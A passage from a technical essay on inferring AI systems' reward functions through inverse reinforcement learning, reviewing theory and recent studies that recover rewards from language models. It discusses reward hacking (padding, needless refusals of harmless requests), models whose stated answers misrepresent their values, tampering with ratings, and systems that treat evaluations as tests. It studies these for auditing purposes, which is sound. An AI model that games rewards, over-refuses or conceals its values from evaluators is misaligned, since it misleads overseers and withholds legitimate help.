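R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path, the agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, and with discounting the two amounts cancel. Provided that every final state has a potential of zero, only the starting state's potential is left over, so every plan from that state gains or loses the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from this *potential shaping* and the usual rescaling, no change to the reward is guaranteed to keep the best plans the same in every environment.

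Shaping can blur the difference between means and ends. Suppose an AI agent can either request access to a server and then do a repair there worth 10, or do another job worth 3. The request earns nothing in itself, and there is no discounting. If shaping gives the state of having access a potential of 4, the request earns 4 and the repair earns 6. The total is still 10, so the agent behaves exactly as before. But access now has value in itself, whereas under the original reward it was only a means to the repair. Anyone worried about AI systems seeking power would care which reward was right.

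The two rewards make the same predictions in every environment if the 4 depends on gaining access. But researchers often infer one number for each state and action, which assigns the 4 to the request itself, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose the server starts refusing all requests, and an agent that asks gets nothing else. An agent with the original reward would take the other job, since 3 is more than 0, while an agent with the inferred reward would keep asking for access, since 4 is more than 3.

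For a particular task, even more changes to the reward leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all of these changes and uses the result to explain why combining data from several tasks reduces ambiguity about the reward.

### When the planner is unknown

So far the *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour, has been either perfect or noisy in a known way. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if researchers have to infer the planner too. A robot that always takes the clean route may be rational and dislike mud. It may instead be anti-rational, liking mud but always picking the worst option by its own standards. Or it may have no reward at all and just follow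 a rule to take the clean route. Its behaviour is the same in each case. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour.

More data does not help distinguish the rational robot from the anti-rational one, because they act alike in every environment. They also make the same held-out choices, so the test used earlier to expose trivial utility functions cannot distinguish them either.

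Favouring simpler explanations of behaviour doesn't single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy and takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. It also takes very little code to turn a policy into a planner that always follows it, paired with zero reward, so this empty explanation is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of a reward and making its planner anti-rational also adds very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

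Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. They argue only informally that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the empty one. A realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

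An AI that acted on a reward inferred from a person might maximise the opposite of what the person wants. The harm is less obvious when people use an inferred reward only to judge an AI, because an anti-rational planner with the reversed reward predicts the same behaviour as a rational planner with the original reward. The predictions differ only if researchers keep the reward and change the planner, as they do when they ask what the same system would do if it were more capable. For example, a robot that likes mud but chooses badly would go to the mud if it learned to choose well.

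Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. The paper calls these *normative assumptions* and suggests that a few of them, together with enough data, might determine the rest. Some earlier work assumed particular failings, such as short-sighted planning or hyperbolic discounting, and inferred their strength along with the preferences. A later method starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a systematically irrational agent. Another idea is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited computation, though Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to apply.

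Researchers can often find out how far ahead an AI system searched and what information it had, and can run it again with more time. If it chooses differently once it has a relevant fact, its first choice was probably a mistake. Even this inference relies on the normative assumption that the better-informed choice is closer to what the system values. That assumption is reasonable, but it would be false for a system that was easier to manipulate when it had more information.

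### Mistaking skill for values

By the same theorem, researchers can always keep the reward function fixed across capability levels and attribute every change in behaviour to the planner. If a system that had always avoided tampering starts to tamper, they can say that it still dislikes tampering but its planner has developed a blind spot. The claim that one reward function describes a system at every capability level is therefore meaningful only if researchers specify, before they see the data, which changes in the planner they allow. For example, they might allow deeper search or less noise, but no new blind spots.

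The opposite mistake is to assume the planner stays the same and attribute every change in behaviour to the reward. Researchers can make this mistake when the agent's search is too short, as in the earlier example of an agent between a small reward and a large one, or when the agent discounts later rewards. If a reward one step later counts for a quarter as much, the agent in the server example values requesting access at 0.25·10 = 2.5 and takes the other job for 3. Researchers who assume that it does not discount will conclude that it values the repair at less than 3. If a more capable version has a discount factor of 0.9, it values requesting access at 0.9·10 = 9 and does so, and the same researchers will report that its values have changed.

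Two papers by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study how a wrong planner model affects the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the exact conditions under which each standard model tolerates error. These models assume that the agent is optimal, is *Boltzmann-rational* (choosing actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value), or maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the observed policy is slightly disturbed or the planner model has wrong parameters, such as a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate think that models of human behaviour will never realistically be free of such errors, so the useful question is how much error an inference can withstand. An AI's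 planner may be easier to describe, but it also changes as the AI improves.

Researchers can also be wrong about which options the agent had, an error that Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied in 2021, according to Skalse and Abate. This error is especially dangerous when comparing systems at different capability levels. A weak system may never tamper because it doesn't know how. If researchers count tampering among its options, they will infer that it dislikes tampering, and the dislike will seem stronger in weaker systems because they tamper less often. When a later version works out how to tamper and does so, its values will appear to have reversed. Before counting tampering as an option, researchers need separate evidence that the weak system could have tampered and knew it.

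Models that assume an agent's behaviour is noisy treat its mistakes as random, so a mistake the agent makes every time counts as strong evidence that it wanted the result. For example, a robot that never takes a shortcut because it doesn't notice it will seem to dislike the shortcut.

### Varying the environment

If the planner is known, researchers can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity by watching the agent in more than one setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out when this succeeds. Their agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and so takes each action with probability

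π(a|s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where λ sets the amount of randomness.

They first show how much a single environment leaves open. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function gives the agent the observed policy and makes v the value of each state:

R(s, a) = λ·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′).

The last two terms amount to potential shaping. With ten states and four actions in each, the reward function has 40 numbers, but the policy provides only 30 independent ones because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The ten missing numbers are the values of the states. The observed choices depend on the immediate reward combined with the value of what comes next, and behaviour in a single environment isn't enough to separate the two.

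A second environment, or a second discount factor, can distinguish between reward functions that fit the same policy. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two settings differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to adding a constant. The settings differ enough when adding a constant is the only change to the state values that could alter the reward while leaving both policies the same.

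The server example shows why this works. With no discounting, the original reward (0 for the request and 10 for the repair) and the shaped one (4 and 6) both lead the agent to ask for access. If reward at the next step counts for only a quarter as much, asking is worth 0.25·10 = 2.5 under the original reward and 4 + 0.25·6 = 5.5 under the shaped one. The other job is worth 3, so an agent with the original reward takes that job, while an agent with the shaped reward still asks for access. Researchers who know the discount factor can therefore tell the two rewards apart by observing which option the agent chooses.

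The theorem assumes that the agent has the same reward in both environments and that researchers know its exact policies, the transition probabilities, the discount factors and λ. It fails if the environments are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this failure in terms of reward shaping. If shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second produces the same new reward, researchers cannot tell the old and new rewards apart. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the inferred reward, even when the difference is enough in principle to identify it.

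The theorem assumes that both agents have the same reward, so applying it to a weak and a strong version of an AI would assume what the researchers want to find out. They could still use the approach to refute that assumption. With ten states and four actions, requiring the two rewards to match gives 40 equations in 20 unknowns, the state values. Different rewards would usually leave these equations without a solution, but so would a wrong planner model, so a failure would not show which assumption was wrong. It is safer to observe each version in several environments, infer its reward separately, and then compare the two rewards using a distance measure that ignores harmless differences such as shaping.

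Observing an agent up to a known deadline can take the place of observing it in a second environment. At the last step, the agent has no future rewards to weigh, so its choices show how the immediate rewards of the available actions compare. Its earlier choices then link the rewards in different states. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward doesn't change over time, the final reward is known, and the agent can reach enough of the environment in enough different ways, its behaviour up to the deadline identifies the reward up to a constant. Observers need to see many runs because the policy is different at each step.

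### Varying the task

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) varies the task instead. It assumes that a person has one fixed reward function, which covers things like safety and courtesy, and that each task adds a known reward. The person is assumed to act optimally for the sum of the two.

An observer who can choose the tasks can identify the fixed reward quickly. Suppose the person starts in some state and can either stay there or move permanently to a reference state with reward 0. Suppose also that the starting state's unknown reward is −0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. With no added reward, the person leaves, so the unknown reward is at most 0. With 0.5 added for staying, the person stays, so it is at least −0.5. With 0.25 added, the person leaves, so it is at most −0.25. Each task halves the range of possible rewards, which is about 0.002 wide after ten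 tasks. The observer can do this for every state at once.

The same idea could measure an AI's aversion to tampering. Researchers would offer larger and larger rewards for tampering in a sandbox until the system accepted. Because they know the size of the added reward, they would learn how strong the aversion is as well as its direction, even from a system that made no mistakes. But this works only if the system values the added reward as much as the researchers assume. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, prizes that models should have preferred did not improve their writing, possibly because the models didn't believe the prizes were real. A system that thought the offer was a test might refuse every amount.

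Observers usually cannot choose the tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that acts on the person's behalf. It keeps a region of possible reward functions, acts on the one at the centre, and removes part of the region whenever the person shows it a significantly better way to act. For any sequence of tasks, the number of significant mistakes grows no faster than d²·log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown rewards and ε is the size of error that counts as a mistake.

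This guarantee limits mistakes but doesn't ensure that the algorithm finds the right reward. If the same kinds of task keep coming up, the algorithm stops making mistakes and stops learning. Its estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only when no possible task could produce another mistake.

### Watching an agent improve

All of these methods assume that the agent has finished learning. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the agent's learning as evidence. In its example, Bob watches Alice learn a board game whose rules he does not know. Her early mistakes and corrections show him what to avoid as well as what to do.

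They assume that the learner improves in a particular way. It works out the value of each action on the assumption that it will follow its current policy π₁ from then on (counting a bonus for randomness), and then adopts a new policy π₂ that makes an action exponentially more likely the higher its value. If the observer knows both policies, this reward explains the change:

r(s, a) = α·ln π₂(a|s) + αγ·E[KL(π₁‖π₂) at the next state].

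α sets the amount of randomness, E is the average over possible next states, and KL measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The result equals the true reward up to potential shaping. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the observer can recover that reward up to a constant.

Jacq and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the best possible score was 5.68. The learner's policy scored −19.7 before an improvement and 0.72 after it. An agent trained on the reward inferred from that single improvement scored 5.68. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 moves after each update and assumed the wrong amount of randomness (0.7 instead of 0.3). The observer still outscored the learner on average with three of four learning methods, including one whose improvements were random. With Q-learning, a standard method that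 breaks the assumption, the observer scored 3.65 and the learner scored 3.99, a gap well within the variation between runs.

These results suggest that the method tolerates some error in the model of the learner. But the scores measure how well the inferred reward works in the grid where Jacq and colleagues inferred it, not whether it would predict behaviour in a different environment. Predicting behaviour in a new environment is harder because shaping depends on which states actions lead to.

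Later methods make other assumptions about the learner. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the parameters of each successive policy as well as examples of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses behaviour alone, but assumes that the learning rate is small and known to the observer.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how little an observer can assume about a learner and still infer its rewards. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward function, because such a learner need not reveal how its rejected options compare. In a setting with one state, though, the observer can guess whatever the learner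 did last and predict the best action almost as well as the learner finds it. The observer can do better if the learner keeps choosing in a noisy, Boltzmann-rational way while its estimates approach the true rewards. An observer who knows how noisy the choices are, and fixes the sum of the rewards, can then estimate the rewards from the frequency of each action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that similar guarantees hold for predicting such a learner's policy, but have not proved it.

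Some ambiguity remains even if the observer sees every step of learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. With the right starting estimates, both learners make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. An apparent reward for gaining access to a server could instead be an initial estimate that access is useful.

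Inference from improving agents finds the reward that explains why a policy changed. It seems well suited to the proposal because developers can save copies of a model throughout training. However, a person practising a game changes how they play because they want to win, whereas an AI trained by reinforcement learning changes because of the reward its developers chose. A perfect inference from the saved copies might therefore recover the developers' reward, which they already know, without showing what the system would pursue once training stopped.

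## Recovering a reward function from a language model

Most researchers who apply IRL to language models start with a reward they already know. They train a model on that reward, try to infer it from the trained model, and compare the two. However, the model may have learned something other than the training reward. If a model trained against toxic text learned only to avoid swear words, a method that correctly inferred "avoid swear words" would score poorly. A high score therefore suggests that the model learned roughly the training reward and that the method recovered it, but a low score could mean that either the training or the inference failed.

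Some methods need only the text that a model writes. Others need the probability the model gives to each word, or its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

### Inferring a reward from text

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar et al., 2024) was an early attempt to recover a reward function from a language model, using two small models trained to avoid toxic text. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) estimated a range of plausible reward functions instead of a single one. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou et al., 2025) gave extra weight to the examples that the inferred reward function gets wrong. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) used an inferred reward function to look for reward hacking.

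All four methods compare a tuned model with the same model before tuning. Both models answer the same prompts, and the researchers look for a reward that scores the tuned model's answers higher. In the simplest version, a fixed network turns each answer into a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The researchers adjust the weights until the tuned model's answers usually score higher. Even the methods that need only text need answers from both models, and outsiders often can't get the untuned version of a commercial model.

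| Study | Models | Known objective | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70M and 410M parameters | Low toxicity | 84.2% and 88.5% of comments classified correctly |
| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, 70M to 8B | Low toxicity | 75.2% (1B) and 77.3% (8B) of pairs ordered correctly |
| Bou and colleagues | 1B and 8B | Helpfulness | 72.5% (1B) and 72.9% (8B) of pairs ordered correctly |
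| Patel and colleagues | Four models, 135M to 410M | Low toxicity | Up to 0.92 at separating toxic from non-toxic text (chance is 0.5) |
| Beigi and colleagues | 7B to 8B | Five reward models | Rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known reward |

These figures measure different things. Joselowitz and colleagues checked whether the inferred reward classified online comments the same way human labels did. Both of their inferred rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did, so a perfect copy of the training reward would have scored lower. Their main experiment also seems to have used labelled comments as stand-ins for ideal outputs before and after tuning. If so, it mostly shows that one can train a toxicity classifier on a small model's features.

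Bou and colleagues measured how often the inferred reward ranked the tuned model's text above the untuned model's. Even the true reward might not do this every time. On a set of high-risk prompts, the untuned models wrote something toxic only 12% to 26% of the time, so in many pairs neither text is toxic and the true reward gives both similar scores. An inferred reward could also rank the tuned model's text higher by detecting some other trace of the tuning, such as a phrase the tuned model often uses.

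Beigi and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they scored the same answers with the inferred reward and the known one. The two rewards agreed on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs, and 89% to 93% of the answers in one reward's top tenth were also in the other's. The paper's introduction gives a rank correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but in its results table 0.89 is the highest of the five correlations. The lowest, 0.81, was for a reward model that combines several objectives. This would be expected if broad objectives are harder to recover, but it is only one case.

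### When a better classifier is a worse reward

An inferred reward can rank texts well but still be wrong about how far apart their rewards are. Patel and colleagues measured this error with STARC, a distance that removes differences of scale and zero point before comparing two rewards. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 2 for exact opposites. For example, if three texts have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, subtracting the average and rescaling gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Inferred rewards of 10, 1 and 0 put the texts in the right order, but they become 0.50, −0.21 and −0.29, a STARC distance of 0.42 from the true reward.

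The method searches for *failures*, pairs of texts that the current reward orders wrongly or scores almost equally. It then fits a correction to these pairs, requiring a wider gap between the two texts' rewards. On a model with 410 million parameters, this raised the score for separating toxic from non-toxic text from 0.885 to 0.922, but the distance from the true reward grew from 0.709 to 0.822. Using true toxicity labels to find the failures reduced the distance to 0.628, but an auditor with those labels would already know the objective.

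The paper's text says the version without labels had the lowest distance, but this contradicts the paper's table. The paper also proves that extra constraints leave fewer possible rewards, and concludes that they cannot increase the distance to the true reward. That conclusion holds only if the true reward satisfies the extra constraints. If two texts score almost equally because they are equally toxic, a method that forces their scores apart excludes the true reward. This could explain why the better classifier was a worse reward function.

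These errors matter for the proposal because the odds at which a system would start to tamper depend on the distances as well as the order.

### How much uncertainty remains

Joselowitz and colleagues observed non-identifiability directly. They saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and found eight that classified text about equally well but distributed their scores differently. Some heavily penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers count this as a strength because a developer can pick the reward that suits the task, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which reward describes the model.

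Bou and colleagues therefore keep a *posterior*, a distribution that records how plausible each set of reward weights is given the data. Their audit has three stages:

1. Estimate the posterior from pairs of tuned and untuned answers.
2. Update it with new batches of data, check that it narrows, and flag texts whose reward is still uncertain.
3. Train the untuned model on the average reward, and compare the result with training on the true reward.

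The posterior narrowed over five batches in both the toxicity and the helpfulness experiments. This is encouraging, but a posterior can narrow around a wrong answer if the true reward is not among the candidates, which here were all weighted sums of fixed features. In one comparison, fitting in batches produced a far narrower posterior than fitting in a single round, but the inferred reward ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly (75.2% against 76.0%).

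The paper also reports that a larger model gives a narrower posterior, and concludes that its reward is easier to identify. But the measure sums the log variance over all the reward weights, and a larger model has more of them. If the features are the models' full internal states, the 8B model has 4,096 weights and the 1B model has 2,048. The totals of −1,285 and −897 then average about −0.31 and −0.44 per weight, so the larger model's weights are slightly less certain on average.

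The uncertainty estimates do help detect unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the uncertainty of the reward separated the affected outputs from clean ones well (0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance). A toxicity score alone did little better than chance. The uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with how unusual a text was. Much of that correlation follows from the arithmetic. If a weight is uncertain by 0.1, the reward is uncertain by 0.2 for a text with a feature value of 2, and by 2 for a text with a value of 20. The estimates would not flag familiar text that gets a wrong reward with low uncertainty.

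### Training a new model on the inferred reward

All four groups also trained models on the rewards they had inferred. This tests the rewards more thoroughly than measuring their accuracy, because training pushes the model towards whatever output gets the highest reward, much as in Garrabrant's check for scaling up. A flaw that hardly affects accuracy on ordinary text can then dominate the model's behaviour.

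When Bou and colleagues used the reward inferred from the first batch alone, a 1B model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". The rewards from later batches produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Patel and colleagues reduced toxicity to about 6% of outputs with their method and 9% with standard inverse reinforcement learning, compared with 4% with the true reward.

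In Joselowitz and colleagues' experiments, the 70M model wrote toxic text on 12.4% of test prompts before tuning, 6.7% after tuning on the original reward, and 6.2% after tuning on the inferred reward. Tuning the 410M model on the original reward only reduced its rate from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the similar result with the inferred reward (22.3%) is weak evidence that the two rewards work equally well.

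Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from the original tuned model with answers from a model trained on the inferred reward. The new model won between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without fitting a separate reward. The DPO model matched the original slightly better, winning 49.6% of the time against 48.1% for the model trained on the inferred reward. A model can therefore reproduce the tuned behaviour without anyone recovering an explicit reward, just as Ziebart's taxi model could imitate drivers without finding their true preferences.

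In each case, the retrained model started from the same kind of untuned model as the original and was given similar prompts. The tests show that the inferred reward is a good substitute under those conditions, but not how a more capable model trained on it would behave with options that the original model lacked.

### Using the reward to find reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues make the most use of an inferred reward. They train a reward network to pick the tuned model's answer out of five, where the other four come from the untuned model. They then split the network's score into parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that expresses activations as a sum of a few features at a time. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward, and people can read the texts that activate it most.

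To find the features behind reward hacking, the researchers collect examples in which the model earned a high score by a known trick. Suppose a feature for restating the question normally adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.6 in the hacked examples. That is four standard deviations above normal, and the method flags any feature more than two above if it raises the reward.

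For a model that had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features, including padding, needless caveats and repetition. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19, mostly refusal phrases and hedging. The flagged part of the reward separated hacked from normal answers with scores of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules suited to each kind of hacking. Penalising the flagged features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

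This is good evidence that an inferred reward can help repair a known fault. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so people must already know what the hacking looks like. A system that has never had the chance to tamper with its rating provides no such examples.

### What the size comparisons leave out

Joselowitz et al. and Bou et al. both recovered toxicity rewards somewhat better from their larger models. For helpfulness, the gain from 1B to 8B was only 0.4 percentage points. Even the clearer gains are hard to interpret, because both groups fitted each reward to features from the model under study. Larger models represent text better, so a reward built on their features could classify text better even if tuning had shaped the behaviour of the smaller and larger models equally clearly.

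None of the four groups reports inferring a reward from a small model and using it, unchanged, to predict a larger model's answers, which is the comparison that matters most for the proposal. The first three groups had most of what they needed for it, because each tuned models of different sizes against a single toxicity classifier, so the known reward did not change with size. Patel and colleagues also used a separate small network to turn text into features, so they could have applied one model's reward directly to another model's text. Beigi and colleagues tested models from three families, but all were about the same size.

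The objectives were also limited, since all the experiments concern the quality of single pieces of text. Bou and colleagues used continuations of only about 20 *tokens* (words or parts of words). No experiment involves a long task in which a model could gain access to a server or weigh one outcome in the world against another. The method is not confined to narrow faults such as toxicity, because helpfulness and the five reward models of Beigi and colleagues are much broader. But the models have at most 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best of 2026.

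Every method also assumes a planner, usually one that picks higher-reward text more often, with a fixed amount of noise. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests checking inferred rewards against cognitive science models of how people infer each other's goals from what they say and do. This would show how much a result depends on the assumed planner, though a language model's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

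### The reward implicit in probabilities

Researchers who can read a model's output probabilities can skip the fitting. Suppose tuning rewards good answers but penalises moving too far from the original model. The tuned model then maximises

average reward − β·KL(tuned‖untuned),

where KL measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved and β sets how strongly the training resists that movement. The best possible model gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

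P_tuned(y|x) = P_untuned(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·ln[P_tuned(y|x) / P_untuned(y|x)] + β·ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so only the logarithm of the ratio affects which answer is better. If tuning raises one answer's probability from 10% to 40% and lowers another's from 20% to 10%, their rewards without the last term are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and ln ½ ≈ −0.69 when β is 1. Beigi and colleagues' network estimates this quantity from samples of text.

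This calculation works even if the developers didn't use reinforcement learning. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that any tuned model is the best possible one for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. The reward therefore fits perfectly by construction, like a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever happened, and is informative only if it predicts other behaviour.

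The log-ratio also describes only what tuning changed. Suppose one model tampers 20% of the time, another tampers 0.1% of the time, and tuning changed neither rate. For both models, the ratio for tampering is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so an evaluator who looked only at the log-ratio could not distinguish the model that often tampers from the one that hardly ever does.

One could instead look for a reward in a single model's probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. They prove that this "endogenous" reward is equivalent to one learned through offline inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. For a model trained only to predict text, that behaviour is the training text, so the reward explains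 what the people who wrote the text did. The reward may be useful for grading answers, since people often write sensible things, but it is weaker evidence about what a system built on the model would pursue.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a similar result for models tuned on example answers. The logarithm of each token's probability splits into a reward for the task and a difference between two potentials, as in potential shaping. The potentials largely cancel over a complete answer but not for a single token. A likely token may therefore be good in itself or may only lead to good text later, just as access to the server may be valued in itself or only for the repair it makes possible.

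A reward based on a language model's probabilities can also depend on wording. "The payment failed" and "The payment did not go through" mean the same thing, but a model may give them very different probabilities, and so different rewards. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) questions this use of probabilities in its title. To get a reward for outcomes, researchers would at least have to combine the probabilities of the many texts that describe or bring about the same outcome.

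### Applying a small model's reward to a large one

Mitchell and colleagues found a way to carry the log-ratio from one model size to another. Their technique, *emulated fine-tuning*, multiplies a large untuned model's probabilities by the change that tuning made in a small one:

P(y|x) ∝ P_large untuned(y|x) · P_small tuned(y|x) / P_small untuned(y|x).

Their example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With made-up probabilities for three possible answers, the calculation might go like this:

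| Answer | Small untuned | Small tuned | Ratio | Large untuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city | 30% | 48% | 1.6 | 45% | 85% |
| Wrong city | 30% | 48% | 1.6 | 5% | 9% |
| Year of birth | 40% | 4% | 0.1 | 50% | 6% |

Tuning has taught the small model to answer with a place, but it can't identify the right one. The large model has the information needed to name the city but has not learned to answer the question asked. Combining the two models usually gives the right answer. The researchers combine them one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole answers.

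The researchers tested the technique on three model families, applying the tuning from a 7B model to untuned models of 65B, 70B and 180B parameters. GPT-4 judged the answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 factual questions. The combined models made up nearly 70% of the difference in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models, but a smaller share of the difference in helpfulness. Helpfulness improved more when the researchers applied a large model's tuning to a small untuned model.

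If the small and large models had learned the same reward, and the method were exact, the combination would have matched the large tuned model on both measures. Its shortfall in helpfulness suggests the models learned different rewards. This evidence is indirect, though, because GPT-4 judged the models' answers and nobody compared the two rewards. Developers may also have tuned the two sizes differently. In one family, the larger tuned model had 33B parameters while the large untuned one had 65B. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge. It agreed with human raters only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained a factual error, although a closer check of 30 disagreements found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

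A second experiment gives better evidence that some preferences carry over from a smaller model to a larger one. Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to tune one 7B model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then blended the two log-ratios in different proportions. As the blend moved towards helpfulness, answers became steadily more helpful and more often harmful. The same blends also steered an untuned 70B model in the intended direction, with a better trade-off between the two goals.

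The formula imposes the small model's reward on the large one, so it doesn't show that the large model shares the small one's values. It predicts how a large tuned model would behave if tuning had taught both models the same reward. Researchers then have to check that prediction against a model that developers actually tuned at the larger size.

The small model's reward may also reflect its limitations. Suppose tuning taught the small model to answer "I don't know" to hard questions because it usually got them wrong. The ratio for "I don't know" would be high, so the combined model would give that answer even to questions the large model could answer correctly. The ratio would make this look like a preference for modesty, when it was a sensible response to gaps in the small model's knowledge that the large model doesn't have.

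Rare outputs cause the most trouble when evaluating a model for dangerous behaviour. The formula divides by the small untuned model's probability, so when that probability is tiny, a small error in it can greatly change the result. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the adjustment for tokens to which the small tuned model assigned low probability. The mildest version reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, but stricter versions increased them. An evaluator couldn't use this fix anyway, because the improbable outputs may be the dangerous ones.

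### Probing a model's activations

Outsiders can sometimes obtain probabilities, but activations are available only to people who can run the model themselves. Mazeika and colleagues used them to look for utilities inside the network. They recorded a model's activations as it read the description of an outcome, and trained a *linear probe* to predict the outcome's utility from them. A linear probe is a weighted sum:

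utility(x) = w·h(x) + b,

where h(x) is the list of activations for outcome x, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. They trained the probe on the model's forced choices between outcomes, and had it predict a variance for each outcome as well. For small models, it predicted choices hardly better than chance. For the largest, it came close to the accuracy of the utilities they had fitted separately.

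If a probe can predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations, that is stronger evidence of an internal ranking than a good fit to the model's answers alone, because the probe uses only the model's representation of a single outcome, before the model compares it with anything. Researchers can also apply a trained probe to a new outcome without asking the model to choose. They should first test it on outcomes left out of its training, because a probe can have thousands of weights and could fit a few hundred outcomes by memorising them.

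A probe trained on a model's answers learns the utilities those answers imply, even if they misrepresent the model's values. For example, if a model values tampering at +30 but its answers imply −50, the probe learns to predict −50. To detect the difference, researchers would have to train a second probe on choices that take effect and check whether it finds the same utilities.

Later work suggests that models represent more than preferences between described outcomes. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trains classifiers on the internal states of models as they reason, and reports that these states contain reward signals. The classifiers worked well on three families of general language models (OLMo, Llama and Mistral), and those trained on one subject area also worked on others. But these signals concern the quality of the reasoning, and a model could represent that a proof is going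 well without preferring outcomes in which it finishes the proof.

The features that Beigi and colleagues found are further removed from the language model because they come from the network the researchers trained to imitate the reward. They show how that network reconstructs the reward, but the language model may represent things differently.

### Prediction and control

Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information that predicts the model's choices. The model may not use that information when it chooses. For example, a probe might detect how cheerful a description sounds. Cheerful descriptions often go with outcomes the model prefers, so the probe would predict well, but changing how the activations represent cheerfulness might not change the model's choices.

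To test whether the direction w influences the model's choices, researchers have to change the activations along it. They could shift the activations while the model reads about a kayak, so that the probe's predicted utility for the kayak rises from 0 to 3, and then ask the model to choose between the kayak and a fall in poverty with a predicted utility of 2. If the model now picks the kayak, and a shift of the same size in a random direction has no such effect, the direction probably influences the choice. If the predicted utilities are right, the kayak should also start to beat other outcomes below 3 and still lose to those above 3. A shift that made the model pick the kayak over everything, or simply mention kayaks more often, would show that the direction influences the model, but not that it represents utility.

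Some of the studies above did change behaviour, but by other means. Mazeika and colleagues altered a model's choices without a probe, by training it on the votes of simulated citizens. Beigi and colleagues reduced needless refusals by training on a corrected reward. Neither result shows that the activations a probe uses to estimate utilities are the ones that produce the model's choices.

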